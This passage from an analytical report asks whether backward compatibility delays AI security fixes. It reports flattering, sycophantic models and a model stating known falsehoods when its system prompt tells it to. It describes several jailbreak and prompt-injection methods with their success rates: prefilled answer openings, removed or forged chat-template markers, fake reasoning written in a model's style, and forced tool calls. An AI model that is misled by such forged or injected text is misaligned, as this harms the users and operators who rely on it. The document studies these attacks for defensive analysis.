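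That arrangement lasted about ten weeks for two of the models. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, records that from 1 December requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash went to newer models. Google warned customers that the newer models did not support some features of the old request format, including prefill. The arrangement was a form of grandfathering, but Google's stated reason was capacity. Google ended the exemption even though some customers would have to rewrite their code.

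### The return of GPT-4o

Users sometimes want an old model back even when no software has broken. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The company later said that some subscribers needed more time to move their work, and that some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

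GPT-4o was known for *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model within days because it made this tendency much worse. In August, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because customers asked for it. This version did not include the April update, but it was still more sycophantic than its replacement, GPT-5. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, OpenAI measured a rate of 14.5% for GPT-4o and under 6% for GPT-5.

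This is evidence of demand for old behaviour, but it is a weaker parallel than a broken application. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, so software built on it kept running. Subscribers had mainly lost a familiar way of talking. Sycophancy can harm the person using the model, but unlike a jailbreak or prompt injection, it doesn't by itself give an outside attacker a way to exploit the model.

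OpenAI also restored GPT-4o alongside GPT-5, rather than bringing the older model's sycophancy into GPT-5. It made GPT-5 warmer that month and said its tests found no increase in sycophancy, so it may have met some of the demand without bringing back the flaw. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

### From broken applications to security fixes

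Companies face pressure to keep old behaviour, but the amount varies widely between updates. One update might turn correct results into incorrect ones in about 2% of a customer's cases, and another in more than a quarter. Companies released all these updates anyway, and the studies contain no evidence that any company withheld a security fix to avoid breaking customers' applications.

The studies also can't show how much a security fix would break. Each study compared whole models, which may differ in many ways, such as training data and size. A narrower change, such as training a model to ignore instructions in a pasted document, might cause far fewer flips, or it might break the applications that depend on the old behaviour. To find out, researchers would need to compare two copies of the same model, one with the fix and one without.

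Developers can reduce the damage, for example with training methods that aim to prevent negative flips. Sheng and Lu instead used the old model for the 10% of requests that seemed most likely to flip. Only one of three tests showed a clear gain in accuracy, of 1.8 points on a small set of programming tasks. This approach would also make downgrade attacks possible.

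## Letting callers write the start of the model's answer

Several companies faced the same publicly known weakness in prefill and handled it differently, which allows a closer look at a single security fix. This is only a rough natural experiment, because the companies also train and filter their models differently.

Anthropic used to encourage developers to use prefill. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, whose sample code calls a model from June 2024, described prefill as a "powerful technique". One example asks Claude for its favourite colour and supplies the start of an answer that picks green, so that Claude only has to explain why. Most developers had more routine uses for prefill, such as keeping the output in a strict data format. In role play, beginning an answer with the character's name helped Claude stay in character over a long conversation.

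Developers also used prefill to resume interrupted answers and to get past unnecessary refusals, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. For example, the developer of a medical reference tool might have supplied the first words of an answer because Claude kept declining harmless questions about overdoses. An attacker does the same with a harmful question, so the serving layer can't distinguish the two uses by request format.

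### Why a supplied opening weakens refusals

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution that depends on the request and the answer so far. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write this as *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁), where *x* is the request and *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*. With prefill, the caller fixes the first *k* tokens. The model then chooses token *k* + 1, using the caller's tokens exactly as it would use tokens it had produced itself.

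This matters because safety training often works by making a refusal very likely immediately after a harmful request. Suppose training makes a model begin with a refusal 99% of the time but barely changes what it writes after it has begun to agree. In the other 1% of cases, the model begins by agreeing and then gives a harmful answer nine times out of ten, because text that starts by agreeing seldom turns into a refusal. Someone who simply asks will get a harmful answer 0.9% of the time, while someone who supplies an agreeable opening will get one 90% of the time.

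These numbers are invented, but they show that to fix the problem in the weights, the developer would need to train the model to break off an answer that has already started badly, as well as to start its own answers well.

### How the companies responded

According to Struppek and colleagues, Vega and colleagues showed in 2023 that simple prefills worked against early open models. By 2024, other researchers were combining prefill with automated searches for adversarial text. Anthropic was therefore still recommending prefill after researchers had published the weakness.

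Anthropic told developers at the time that prefill did not work with extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons at length before it answers. Anthropic later removed prefill entirely with a new generation of models. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, does not support prefill. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released on 17 February, has the same restriction. If a request to either model ends with a partial answer, the interface returns an error.

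Anthropic suggested a replacement for each common use. Developers who need a strict format can use structured outputs, a feature that makes Claude's answer follow a layout they define. Those who want no introductory remarks can ask for that in the system prompt. Developers can resume an interrupted answer by quoting its last words in a new user message. Anthropic offered no new feature for avoiding unnecessary refusals, but said Claude had become better at judging when to refuse.

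Earlier Claude models still accept prefill, so an application can avoid the change by staying on one until Anthropic retires it. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, Haiku 3 in April and Opus 4.1 in August. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, was still on Anthropic's list of current models in late 2026.

Brůna and colleagues report that OpenAI's endpoints ignore a supplied opening and generate a new answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek accepts prefill for its V4 model, released in April 2026, and also lets callers supply the reasoning that comes before the answer. When the researchers ran their tests, Google blocked prefill for Gemini 3 models only at its native endpoint.

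Anthropic told developers that it removed prefill because its models had become capable enough, and good enough at following instructions, that most tasks prefill had been used for no longer needed it. It did not give security as a reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, mentions the change among its safety findings and adds that prefill "was a significant avenue for misuse in prior models", but it doesn't say that this was why Anthropic removed the feature. The misuse probably played a part, though that is an inference.

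The same report suggests that the fix sits mainly in the serving layer. Anthropic let its automated auditor keep using prefill in tests of Opus 4.6. It told the model scoring those tests that any bad behaviour prefill produced was not an opportunity for real-world misuse, because the public interface no longer allowed prefill. Anthropic would have had little reason to give this instruction if it had expected prefill to have no effect on Opus 4.6. This protection works only if every public route to the model blocks prefill.

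### Tests on three models that accepted prefill

Brůna and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, to three models in six ways, for a total of 1,800 test cases. They supplied no opening for the model's answer, the same agreeable phrase every time, or a phrase matched to the request. They tried each option with and without a passage of fake reasoning in favour of complying. The table shows how often the model gave a substantially harmful answer.

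| Text supplied by the researchers | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed opening | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Matched opening | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| Fake reasoning only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fake reasoning and fixed opening | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Fake reasoning and matched opening | 97% | 76% | 0% |

All three models refused nearly every request when the researchers asked directly. Fake reasoning alone had no effect, which Brůna and colleagues attribute to where the supplied text ended. The reasoning ended with a complete sentence, so the model could still begin a refusal, whereas the openings broke off mid-sentence, where the most likely continuation was to comply. Even so, with the fixed opening, DeepSeek V4 Flash started a harmful answer and then stopped itself in 22% of cases.

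In 400 attempts with a supplied opening, the researchers got only three substantially harmful answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. A company that wanted to keep prefill for its customers could therefore in principle have made its model resist the attack instead of removing the format.

It is unclear how much of this resistance comes from training. Google leaves its adjustable safety filters off by default for Gemini 3 models, while Anthropic does not let callers turn off Claude's safeguards, so filters may account for part of the difference. Brůna and colleagues think much of Claude's resistance comes from the model itself. They note that Anthropic tests for susceptibility to prefill in its safety evaluations, and that other researchers have found that recent Claude models can detect, though not reliably, when someone has altered the conversation.

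The attacks were also simple, and a more persistent attacker might have done better against Haiku. That could be why Anthropic removed prefill four months after releasing a model that resisted it so well, although the company has not said so. Grading errors are less of a worry, because they were too rare to explain the gap between 80% and 1%. DeepSeek V4 Flash graded all the answers, including its own. One of the researchers checked 100 of the grades and agreed with 92.

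### Keeping old code running

Anthropic's change broke applications immediately. A software developer writing as ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that there had been "No deprecation period, just gone". In *Discourse AI*, a thread about an add-on for the Discourse forum software, a user asked why a setup that worked with Claude 4.5 now produced a prefill error with Claude 4.6.

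Some applications were still failing months later. In June 2026, a customer of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, which also offers Claude, posted *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* on a Google forum. The customer estimated that more than 70% of requests failed, and included a log with the same error. Another post on that forum, *[Bug] HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model*, reports that ordinary chat with Claude worked but a request to create a file failed, while the same request succeeded with Gemini.

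Some of these developers may have used prefill by accident. An application that sends back the whole conversation might leave one of the model's own messages at the end. Older Claude models accepted such a request and continued from that message, so nobody had a reason to notice. Hyrum's law predicts this kind of accidental dependence, which meant that the fix also disrupted developers who had never chosen to use prefill.

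Programmers soon wrote software to adapt the old requests. ProAndMax published a library that sits between an application and Anthropic's software. When a request ends with a partial answer, the library removes it and adds an instruction to the system prompt telling Claude how to begin. To use it, a developer changes one line of the application's code. Claude now chooses every word of its answer, so it can refuse. However, Claude may not begin exactly as instructed, which could still break a program that expects Claude to complete a half-finished piece of data.

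Agno makes software for building AI agents, and its *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes another method. When the chosen Claude model does not support prefill, Agno adds a user message after the model's last one. The supplied text stays in the conversation, but as a finished earlier turn rather than the start of the new answer. Callers can still misuse finished turns by inventing them, but Anthropic considers that technique less powerful than prefill and says Opus 4.6 is less vulnerable to it than other models. Agno's change gives attackers no new ability, because anyone can already send such a conversation directly.

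Neither adapter can restore prefill, because both run on the customer's side and can send only what Anthropic's interface accepts. Google's compatibility endpoint runs on Google's side, so requests sent through it would bypass the check that blocks prefill if that check exists only at the native address. Brůna and colleagues used the compatibility endpoint for their tests on Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

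It isn't clear whether Google has fixed this since the researchers reported it in May 2026. Google's guide to the compatibility endpoint now covers Gemini 4 Argon but does not mention prefill.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer remove prefill, because whoever runs the model also runs the serving layer and decides what text comes before the model's first word.

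Struppek and colleagues tested 50 such models from six developers. They used 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 23 kinds of opening, with five versions of each. An attack counted as successful only if two separate grading models judged the answer harmful. For the six large recent models with detailed results, the best single kind of opening, with five tries per request, had success rates ranging from 74% for GLM-4.7 to over 90% for several others, including Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. An attacker who tried every opening would have succeeded on nearly every request with most of the models. The lowest rate was 75%, for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

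These rates are not comparable with those of Brůna and colleagues, who made one attempt per request with each method. Trying all the openings takes 115 attempts, and some models produce a harmful answer within that many attempts even without prefill. DeepSeek-R1 did so for 83% of the requests when the researchers repeated each one 115 times without prefill. Prefill made a much bigger difference to Kimi-K2-Thinking, which had one of the highest refusal rates without it.

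Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family. Models that reason before answering sometimes resisted the general-purpose openings, but openings written for a particular model worked better on them. None of the 50 models was nearly as resistant as Claude Haiku 4.5, though nobody has tried the full set of openings on Haiku.

On its own servers, OpenAI ignores openings that callers supply, but the most effective kind of opening worked on more than 90% of requests against GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with published weights.

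How much harm this adds is debatable. Someone who wants a model that never refuses can download one that others have already altered to remove refusals, and Struppek and colleagues used such a model to write most of their openings. Prefill is easier in one respect, because it works on the newest and largest models without anyone altering them first.

### Did compatibility keep prefill alive?

Up to February 2026, Anthropic's support for prefill meets the first three conditions of the four-part test. Researchers had published the weakness, OpenAI's way of handling supplied openings showed that a fix existed, and the eventual removal broke legitimate applications. The fourth condition is harder to judge. If Anthropic dropped prefill because customers mostly no longer needed it, perhaps it had kept prefill because they did. But Anthropic had also been recommending the feature to newcomers, who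 had no old code to protect. A company with no existing customers might well have offered prefill too, so Anthropic's belief that the feature was useful is enough to explain why it stayed.

Anthropic then released a new generation of models without prefill, even though some customers' code relied on it. This counts against the compatibility explanation, at least for new models. Compatibility may explain why the older models still accept prefill, since their users chose them with that feature in place, but Anthropic has not said that this is the reason. The exemption ends when Anthropic retires those models.

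The compatibility argument is even weaker for DeepSeek. It might explain why DeepSeek still accepts prefill, but not why DeepSeek first let callers supply the model's reasoning, because no customer could have depended on that feature before it existed.

Google's compatibility endpoint looks like the best candidate, since it exists for compatibility and let through something that Google had blocked elsewhere. The first two conditions clearly hold. The third is doubtful because OpenAI's own endpoints ignore supplied openings, so an application written for OpenAI's models can't depend on having them continued. Google could have ignored them too, which would have made its endpoint more like the service it imitates. Only customers who had used the endpoint for prefill with earlier Gemini models would have lost anything, and there is no public count of them.

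There is no evidence for or against the fourth condition. Google may have kept prefill working for those customers, or its engineers may have blocked it at one address and forgotten the other. Google's reply to the researchers' report might settle the question, but Brůna and colleagues do not mention receiving one.

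## Conversation histories, tool calls and shared protocols

After Anthropic removed prefill, callers could no longer write the start of Claude's next answer, but they still supplied the whole conversation before it. In September 2026 Anthropic began to limit how callers could change that conversation, but at first it exempted existing accounts. The limits protected against a known abuse, so the exemption is a good test of the compatibility explanation.

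### Why applications rewrite earlier turns

Claude can reason about a problem in text before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers never see this reasoning in full. They receive a *thinking block*, which contains an encrypted copy and sometimes a readable summary, and their application sends the block back with the next request. The API then decrypts the copy so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. For example, Claude might look up a train timetable to find out whether a passenger can make a connection. The timetable arrives in a new request, and without the thinking block Claude would no longer have the reasoning that led to the lookup.

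Applications often change the rest of the conversation between requests. A coding agent that works for hours may replace its oldest messages with a summary, a technique known as *compaction*, to save space and money. Another may insert a reminder for one turn, such as a note telling Claude that the user can't see a tool's output, and then delete it. Others add tools partway through. Developers may also want to edit the history for security, for example to delete a password or an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page.

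The same freedom helped people copy Claude. *Distillation* means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic prohibits unauthorized distillation of Claude and encrypts thinking blocks partly to keep distillers from collecting Claude's reasoning. But *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic article for customers, says that a user who edited the conversation before a thinking block could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. The article calls such edits "a common and publicly documented technique" among large-scale distillers.

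Anthropic presents this as a safety problem in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). It argues that distilled models approach the abilities of the best models but that their developers have released them without equally strong safeguards, which could lead to serious harm in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because distillation lets competitors copy its work at a fraction of the cost. Whichever concern matters more, the behaviour was publicly known to be exploitable, which is all the first condition of the four-part test requires.

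### How the new check works

Anthropic introduced the check with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. It has four steps.

1. Claude produces a thinking block, and the API ties the block to the system prompt, tool definitions and messages that came before it.
2. The application sends the block back as part of a later request.
3. The API compares everything before the block with what was there when Claude produced it.
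4. If nothing has changed, Claude can use the reasoning. If something has changed, the API returns an error. A developer can choose to have the API remove that block and all later thinking blocks instead, and Claude then answers without them.

Applications can therefore add to a conversation but can't change what is already in it. An application that writes the current time into its system prompt before every request would fail the check. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* warns that a link to an image also causes a failure if the address later serves a different file. In that case the developer may not know that the conversation has changed, as one would expect from Hyrum's law.

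Anthropic offers substitutes for the common edits. Its servers can do the compaction, and developers can add new messages that change the available tools or give a reminder for one turn. Developers can also have the API remove thinking blocks, but Anthropic intends this only as a stopgap, because Claude may then produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Deleting a secret is more awkward, since Anthropic's guide for developers, also called *Preserved thinking*, tells them to remove every thinking block after the place where the secret first appeared.

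The company also blocked a downgrade attack in which a distiller moves a conversation from Fable 5.1 to an older model without the check. Models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 can't read Fable 5.1's thinking blocks, and the API removes any such blocks from a request before passing it to them. Anthropic says it restricts the transfer of reasoning from more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

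The check protects only Claude's private reasoning. Callers can still invent earlier turns, provided those turns come without a thinking block.

### Why older accounts were exempt

The table shows which accounts get an error by default when an edited conversation fails the check.

| Model | Release date in 2026 | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Yes | No |
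| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Yes | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Yes | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Yes | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes | Yes |

For about ten weeks, customers with older accounts could use every new Claude model without this protection applying to them, and they can still use four of the models this way. Anthropic has other defences, since it also uses classifiers to detect distillation, and several of its models may refuse requests to reveal their reasoning.

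Anthropic says it started with new accounts because that is "where we see the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse". Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* makes this believable. It describes commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts. If Anthropic keeps banning these accounts and the services keep replacing them, many of the abusive accounts at any moment will be new.

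Results that Anthropic reported on 12 October support the same conclusion. The company said early evidence showed that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. No model enforced the check on older accounts by default at that time, so exempting them can't have left a very large gap. But the figure covers several methods together, so it doesn't show how much this check contributed.

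Anthropic's reason explains why new accounts came first, but it less clearly explains why older accounts were exempted at all. If the check had caused no problems for honest customers, Anthropic could have applied it to everyone on the first day and stopped the remaining abuse too. The obvious problem was that it would break applications. Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier turns has legitimate uses, and names compaction by the customer's own software as probably the most common reason an application would need changes.

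Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* also suggests that the exemption gave customers time to adapt. On older accounts, the API recorded failed checks but acted on them only if the developer had turned on enforcement. Anthropic said it planned to enforce the check for every account on future models, and told developers to "make your application compatible now". It then released three more models with the exemption before releasing one without it.

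The exemption could hide errors from developers who sell tools that customers run with their own Anthropic accounts. Anthropic warned these developers that their own account was probably old, so their tests would pass while customers with new accounts got errors. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, told its customers that enforcement on Fable 5.1 also depended on which provider handled the request, and that providers not yet enforcing the check could start at any time.

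A related protection had no exemption for older accounts. Thinking blocks from Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. Anthropic says this protects private information in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for banned distillers to continue under a new account. When a block comes from the wrong account, the API removes it and answers the request anyway. The answer may be slower and more expensive, but the customer's application keeps running. A fix that degrades service is much easier to impose on everyone than one that returns an error, which may be why Anthropic treated the two protections differently on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, though it has not said so.

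The first three conditions of the test hold. Distillers were known to use the technique, the check was already running for new accounts, and it broke legitimate applications. Anthropic also narrowed the fix, as the fourth condition requires, but gave a different reason for doing so. Judging by the advice to developers, compatibility probably affected how long the exemption lasted. Sparing old accounts is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a company may start where it finds the most abuse.

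If compatibility did play a part, it delayed the error only briefly for existing customers on Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the error among the changes that can break code written for Fable 5.1, and the error no longer depends on the age of the account.

### Google's thought signatures

Google's Gemini models also return their reasoning in encrypted form, as *thought signatures*. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, an application that uses Gemini 3 must send the signature back after the model calls a function, or the request fails. The check covers only function calls made since the user's latest message, and if the model makes several calls at once, only the first needs a signature. Signatures on ordinary text are optional.

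Some conversation histories can't have signatures, because another company's model may have written the earlier part or the application may have called a function without asking the model. For these cases, Google publishes a placeholder that developers can send instead of a signature to skip the check. Google strongly discourages developers from inserting function calls that Gemini didn't make, but accepts that they sometimes have to.

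In the version of the guide for its cloud platform, also called *Thought signatures*, Google says that Gemini 3 enforces signatures more strictly than earlier models because they improve performance in function calling. A signature preserves the state of the model's reasoning so that the model can resume when the function's result arrives. Google calls the placeholder a last resort because using it makes the model perform worse. Google doesn't present signatures as proof of anything. In principle, they could prove that Gemini really made a certain call, but publishing a way to skip the check for compatibility would defeat that purpose.

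The case therefore fails the first condition, since Google describes no attack that the check is supposed to stop. Unlike most of the other cases, it has an openly stated compatibility reason. Google weakened the check so that developers could bring in histories from models that don't produce signatures. That would become a security problem if developers began to treat a successful request as evidence that Gemini had made every function call in it.

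Anthropic meets the same need without a placeholder. A developer can add a turn from another company's model as ordinary text and tool calls, and Claude continues without any reasoning for that turn. Both companies accept tool calls that their own models never made, and customers who switch models in the middle of a task depend on this. Because they accept these calls, neither company can reject every invented history, so their models have to learn to be suspicious of such histories.

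### Forced tool calls

A model normally decides whether to use a tool. Many developers have instead required it to call one, either any tool or a particular one. A travel company might force a timetable lookup so that the model never answers from memory. Other developers have forced a call to a tool that did nothing, just so that the model would have to return its answer in the format specified in the tool's definition.

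Researchers reported in 2024 that forcing function calls could weaken models' refusals. The likely explanation resembles the one for prefill. On Claude models that accept forced tool use, the response starts with the tool call and has no thinking block, so the model can't reason about the request first or begin by declining in ordinary text. It could still write a refusal into the tool call's fields, but a model that has learned to refuse mainly in conversation may not do so reliably.

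Anthropic removed forced tool use in Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and then in Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. These models return an error if a request tries to force a tool call. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists this as a breaking change and tells developers to say in the prompt when Claude should use a tool. Developers who forced calls only to get a fixed output format can use structured outputs instead.

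Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 rejects forced tool calls because the model always thinks before answering, and a forced call would skip that step. Claude would then reason inside the fields of the tool call, which makes their contents worse. Anthropic gave no security reason. Its explanation fits the pattern across models fairly well, since Haiku 5.5, released in October, still accepts forced tool calls and lets developers turn thinking off completely. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to close a route around refusals, it would have had as much reason to close it on Haiku.

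The case meets the first three conditions. The 2024 research made the weakness public, a developer could refuse to accept forced calls, and refusing them would break legitimate applications. Anthropic still accepted forced calls on models as recent as Opus 5, released in July 2026. But a new developer with no existing customers would also have had good reasons to offer the feature, and Anthropic has not said that it kept forced calls for the sake of existing code. The 2024 result also does not show how much forced calls still weakened refusals in models released two years later.

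Fable 5.1 introduced the ban on forced tool calls and the check on edited conversations on the same day. Anthropic applied the ban to every account but the check only to new ones. If it had been generally unwilling to break existing customers' code, it would have exempted them from both. This makes its stated reason for the exemption for thinking blocks more credible, since there is no sign that people who forced tool calls were concentrated in new accounts. The difference could also be practical, because a developer can find and replace one setting much more easily than every piece of code that edits a conversation.

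### Older function fields

OpenAI's first format for tool calling, introduced in 2023, had fields for describing functions and choosing between them. The company soon replaced it with a more general format for tools, but developers had already written a lot of code for the original. The deprecated message type that Google keeps for backward compatibility comes from the original format, where it returned a function's result.

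There is no public evidence that the older message is easier to exploit than the newer one, so the case fails the first condition. Supporting both still creates a risk, because a company that adds a check to the newer format has to remember to add it to the older one. Translating old requests into the new format before checking them would largely avoid this problem without breaking old code.

### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

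Developers once had to write a separate connection between each AI application and each outside service. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for these connections. A program called an MCP server offers tools, such as one that searches a company's files. The AI application gets a list of tools from the server, passes their descriptions to the model, and forwards the model's tool calls to the server. Because the standard is shared, one server can work with applications and models from many companies.

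An MCP server can run elsewhere on the internet or on the same machine as the application. The application usually has to start a local server, so its settings contain a command that launches the server. The two programs then exchange messages directly.

In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that attackers could abuse this launch mechanism to run their own commands. The mechanism starts whatever program is listed in the settings, so anyone who can change the settings can choose the program. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "expected".

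The danger depends on who can edit the settings. If only a laptop's owner can edit them, the mechanism adds no new power, since the owner can already run any program. But if a website lets strangers add their own MCP servers and copies their entries into the launch command without checking them, a stranger can run a program on the website's machine. An agent that can edit its own settings creates a similar risk, because a planted instruction might cause it to add a malicious server. Counting every installed copy of MCP software would therefore greatly overstate the number of systems that an outsider could attack this way.

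There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's answer. The mechanism exists to launch programs, and the protocol has no way to determine which ones a user wants. Developers run MCP servers written in many languages, including servers they have just written themselves. A fixed list of permitted commands would block many of these, and it might not stop an attacker, since a permitted program may be able to start others. On this view, the fault lies with applications that accept settings from strangers, and their developers should check those settings or isolate the server from the rest of the machine.

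That argument relies on every developer taking the same precaution, but many will copy an example or use a standard library and assume that it is safe. A warning before an unfamiliar command runs, or a default that isolates local servers, would protect many of their users while leaving a way to run unusual programs. Some automated systems would still stop working because nobody is present to approve a warning. The maintainers of a shared standard can reasonably disagree about whether they are responsible for providing this protection, but they are in a better position to provide it than thousands of separate developers.

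Under the four-part test, the report by OX Security satisfies the first condition for any later version of the software. The second is only partly met, because isolation and approval can reduce the danger, but no simple change removes it while keeping the mechanism as useful. The third is met because a strict restriction would break legitimate servers. The fourth is not met, because Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", meaning that it did not regard it as a flaw in the protocol, which is one of the rival explanations. Existing users may have made a change less attractive, but Anthropic's reply doesn't mention them.

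A shared protocol can also make security fixes elsewhere harder to adopt. For thinking blocks from Fable 5.2, Anthropic's check on edited conversations treats a changed list of MCP tools as an edit. If a developer hasn't locked the list and a server's operator adds a tool during a conversation, the next request can fail. The check did not count such changes for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, so the stricter version can break an application because of a change made by a third party.

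The launch mechanism is outside the model, so replacing Claude with a newer version or another company's model doesn't change it. Better training could help where an attacker has to persuade the model to change the settings, but not where a stranger can type a command into a web form. Anyone comparing model generations could easily miss this weakness because the usual tests of refusals wouldn't reveal it.

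## System prompts and the markers that separate speakers

Developers often reuse a system prompt through several generations of a model. The rail company in the earlier example tells its model to discuss only rail travel. A new model that took this instruction more literally might refuse to say where to find a taxi outside the station, while one that took it less seriously might start recommending flights. The developer wants the new model to interpret the prompt as the old model did, and to keep obeying it when a user objects.

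A model's obedience to the developer's instructions can conflict with security. The model receives everything as one text, so it can recognise those instructions only by features such as their markers, position or wording. It will also follow an attacker's text that has the same features.

Closer adherence to system prompts can cause problems even without an attacker. In a 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models when system prompts instructed it to state things it knew to be false.

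### Missing markers

Callers can sometimes leave out the markers of a model's chat template. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sent 520 harmful requests to eight models from 2023 and 2024, and used another model to grade the answers. Removing all the markers raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to 50% on Llama 3 and from 6.3% to 76.9% on GPT-3.5, but only from 0% to 12.7% on Llama 2. The refusals that some of these models learned in safety training were apparently much less reliable outside the usual format.

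With markers from a different template instead of the original ones, Llama 3 still gave harmful answers less than 2% of the time, but GPT-3.5 did as badly as it had with no markers.

Jiang and colleagues couldn't run these tests on Gemini or Claude because the interfaces didn't let callers change the format. The serving layer can therefore block this attack on a hosted model with little inconvenience to honest callers, but anyone running a downloaded model can still leave the markers out. Training a model on examples of the attacks, including prefill, made it much more resistant but significantly reduced its general performance.

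### Forged markers

An attacker who can't change the template may still be able to imitate it, for example in a web page that an AI agent will read. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) planted malicious instructions in the results that tools returned to agents. Some instructions were plain text, and others included copies of the target model's markers so that they seemed to come from someone with more authority. The table shows how often the agent carried out the instructions on two standard sets of tests.

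| Model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, forged markers | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8.5% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 4 | 50.1% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Average | 15.1% | 45.9% | 5.2% | 32.1% |

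The most striking case is GLM-4.5, which obeyed none of the plain-text instructions on InjecAgent but more than half of those with forged markers. Whatever it had learned about ignoring instructions in tool results often failed when the text carried the right markers.

Grok-2's template has only a light separator between speakers. Forged markers had almost no effect on it on InjecAgent, but they did have an effect on AgentDojo. Chang, Jun and Lee suggest that clearer markers give forged text more authority. If so, a developer who makes the markers clearer to help the model tell speakers apart may also make forgeries more convincing.

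The attacks worked better when the forged markers more closely resembled the target's own. Changing the markers in a new generation might therefore weaken attacks written for the old one, unless the new model also recognised the old markers for compatibility. The benefit would probably be limited, because forged markers also worked against commercial models whose templates the researchers didn't know, and slightly altered copies remained effective. A filter for exact copies would miss the altered ones.

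### Recognising a speaker by style

Attackers may not need markers. Reasoning models tend to act on the conclusions of their own private reasoning, so an attacker can try to imitate that reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) had another model write fake reasoning in the target model's style, then placed it after a harmful request in an ordinary user message. They tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers at most 4% of the time to direct requests and standard jailbreaks. With the fake reasoning, the rate was above 80% for o4-mini and the two GPT-OSS models, and between 17% and 52% for three GPT-5 models.

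The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Fake reasoning that justified the request with an absurd, irrelevant fact succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible reasoning. But when the researchers rephrased the same arguments without the target's characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%.

To find out why, Ye and colleagues measured how models represent speakers internally. They put identical passages of web text inside the markers for each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, answer and tool result. They then trained a simple classifier to estimate the probability of each role, *P*(role | *h*ₜ), from the network's internal activity *h*ₜ at each token *t*. Because the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could distinguish the roles only by the markers' effect on that activity.

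They applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening in the smaller GPT-OSS model. The model's reasoning received an average reasoning score of 85% with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the markers attributed the whole conversation to the user. The markers made almost no difference to the score of text that already sounded like the model's reasoning.

The same measure predicted whether ordinary prompt injections would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most. This is only a correlation, but the rephrasing experiment makes a causal explanation fairly convincing.

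It is less clear how widely the fake-reasoning result applies, because all six models came from OpenAI. In their prefill tests, Brůna and colleagues found that fake reasoning alone had almost no effect on models from Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, although they put it in a different place and wrote it differently.

Recognising speakers by style may help compatibility, because a model can then interpret an old prompt whose labels are missing or wrong. This tolerance resembles the robustness principle in older software, but it also helps attackers.

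### Training models to rank instructions

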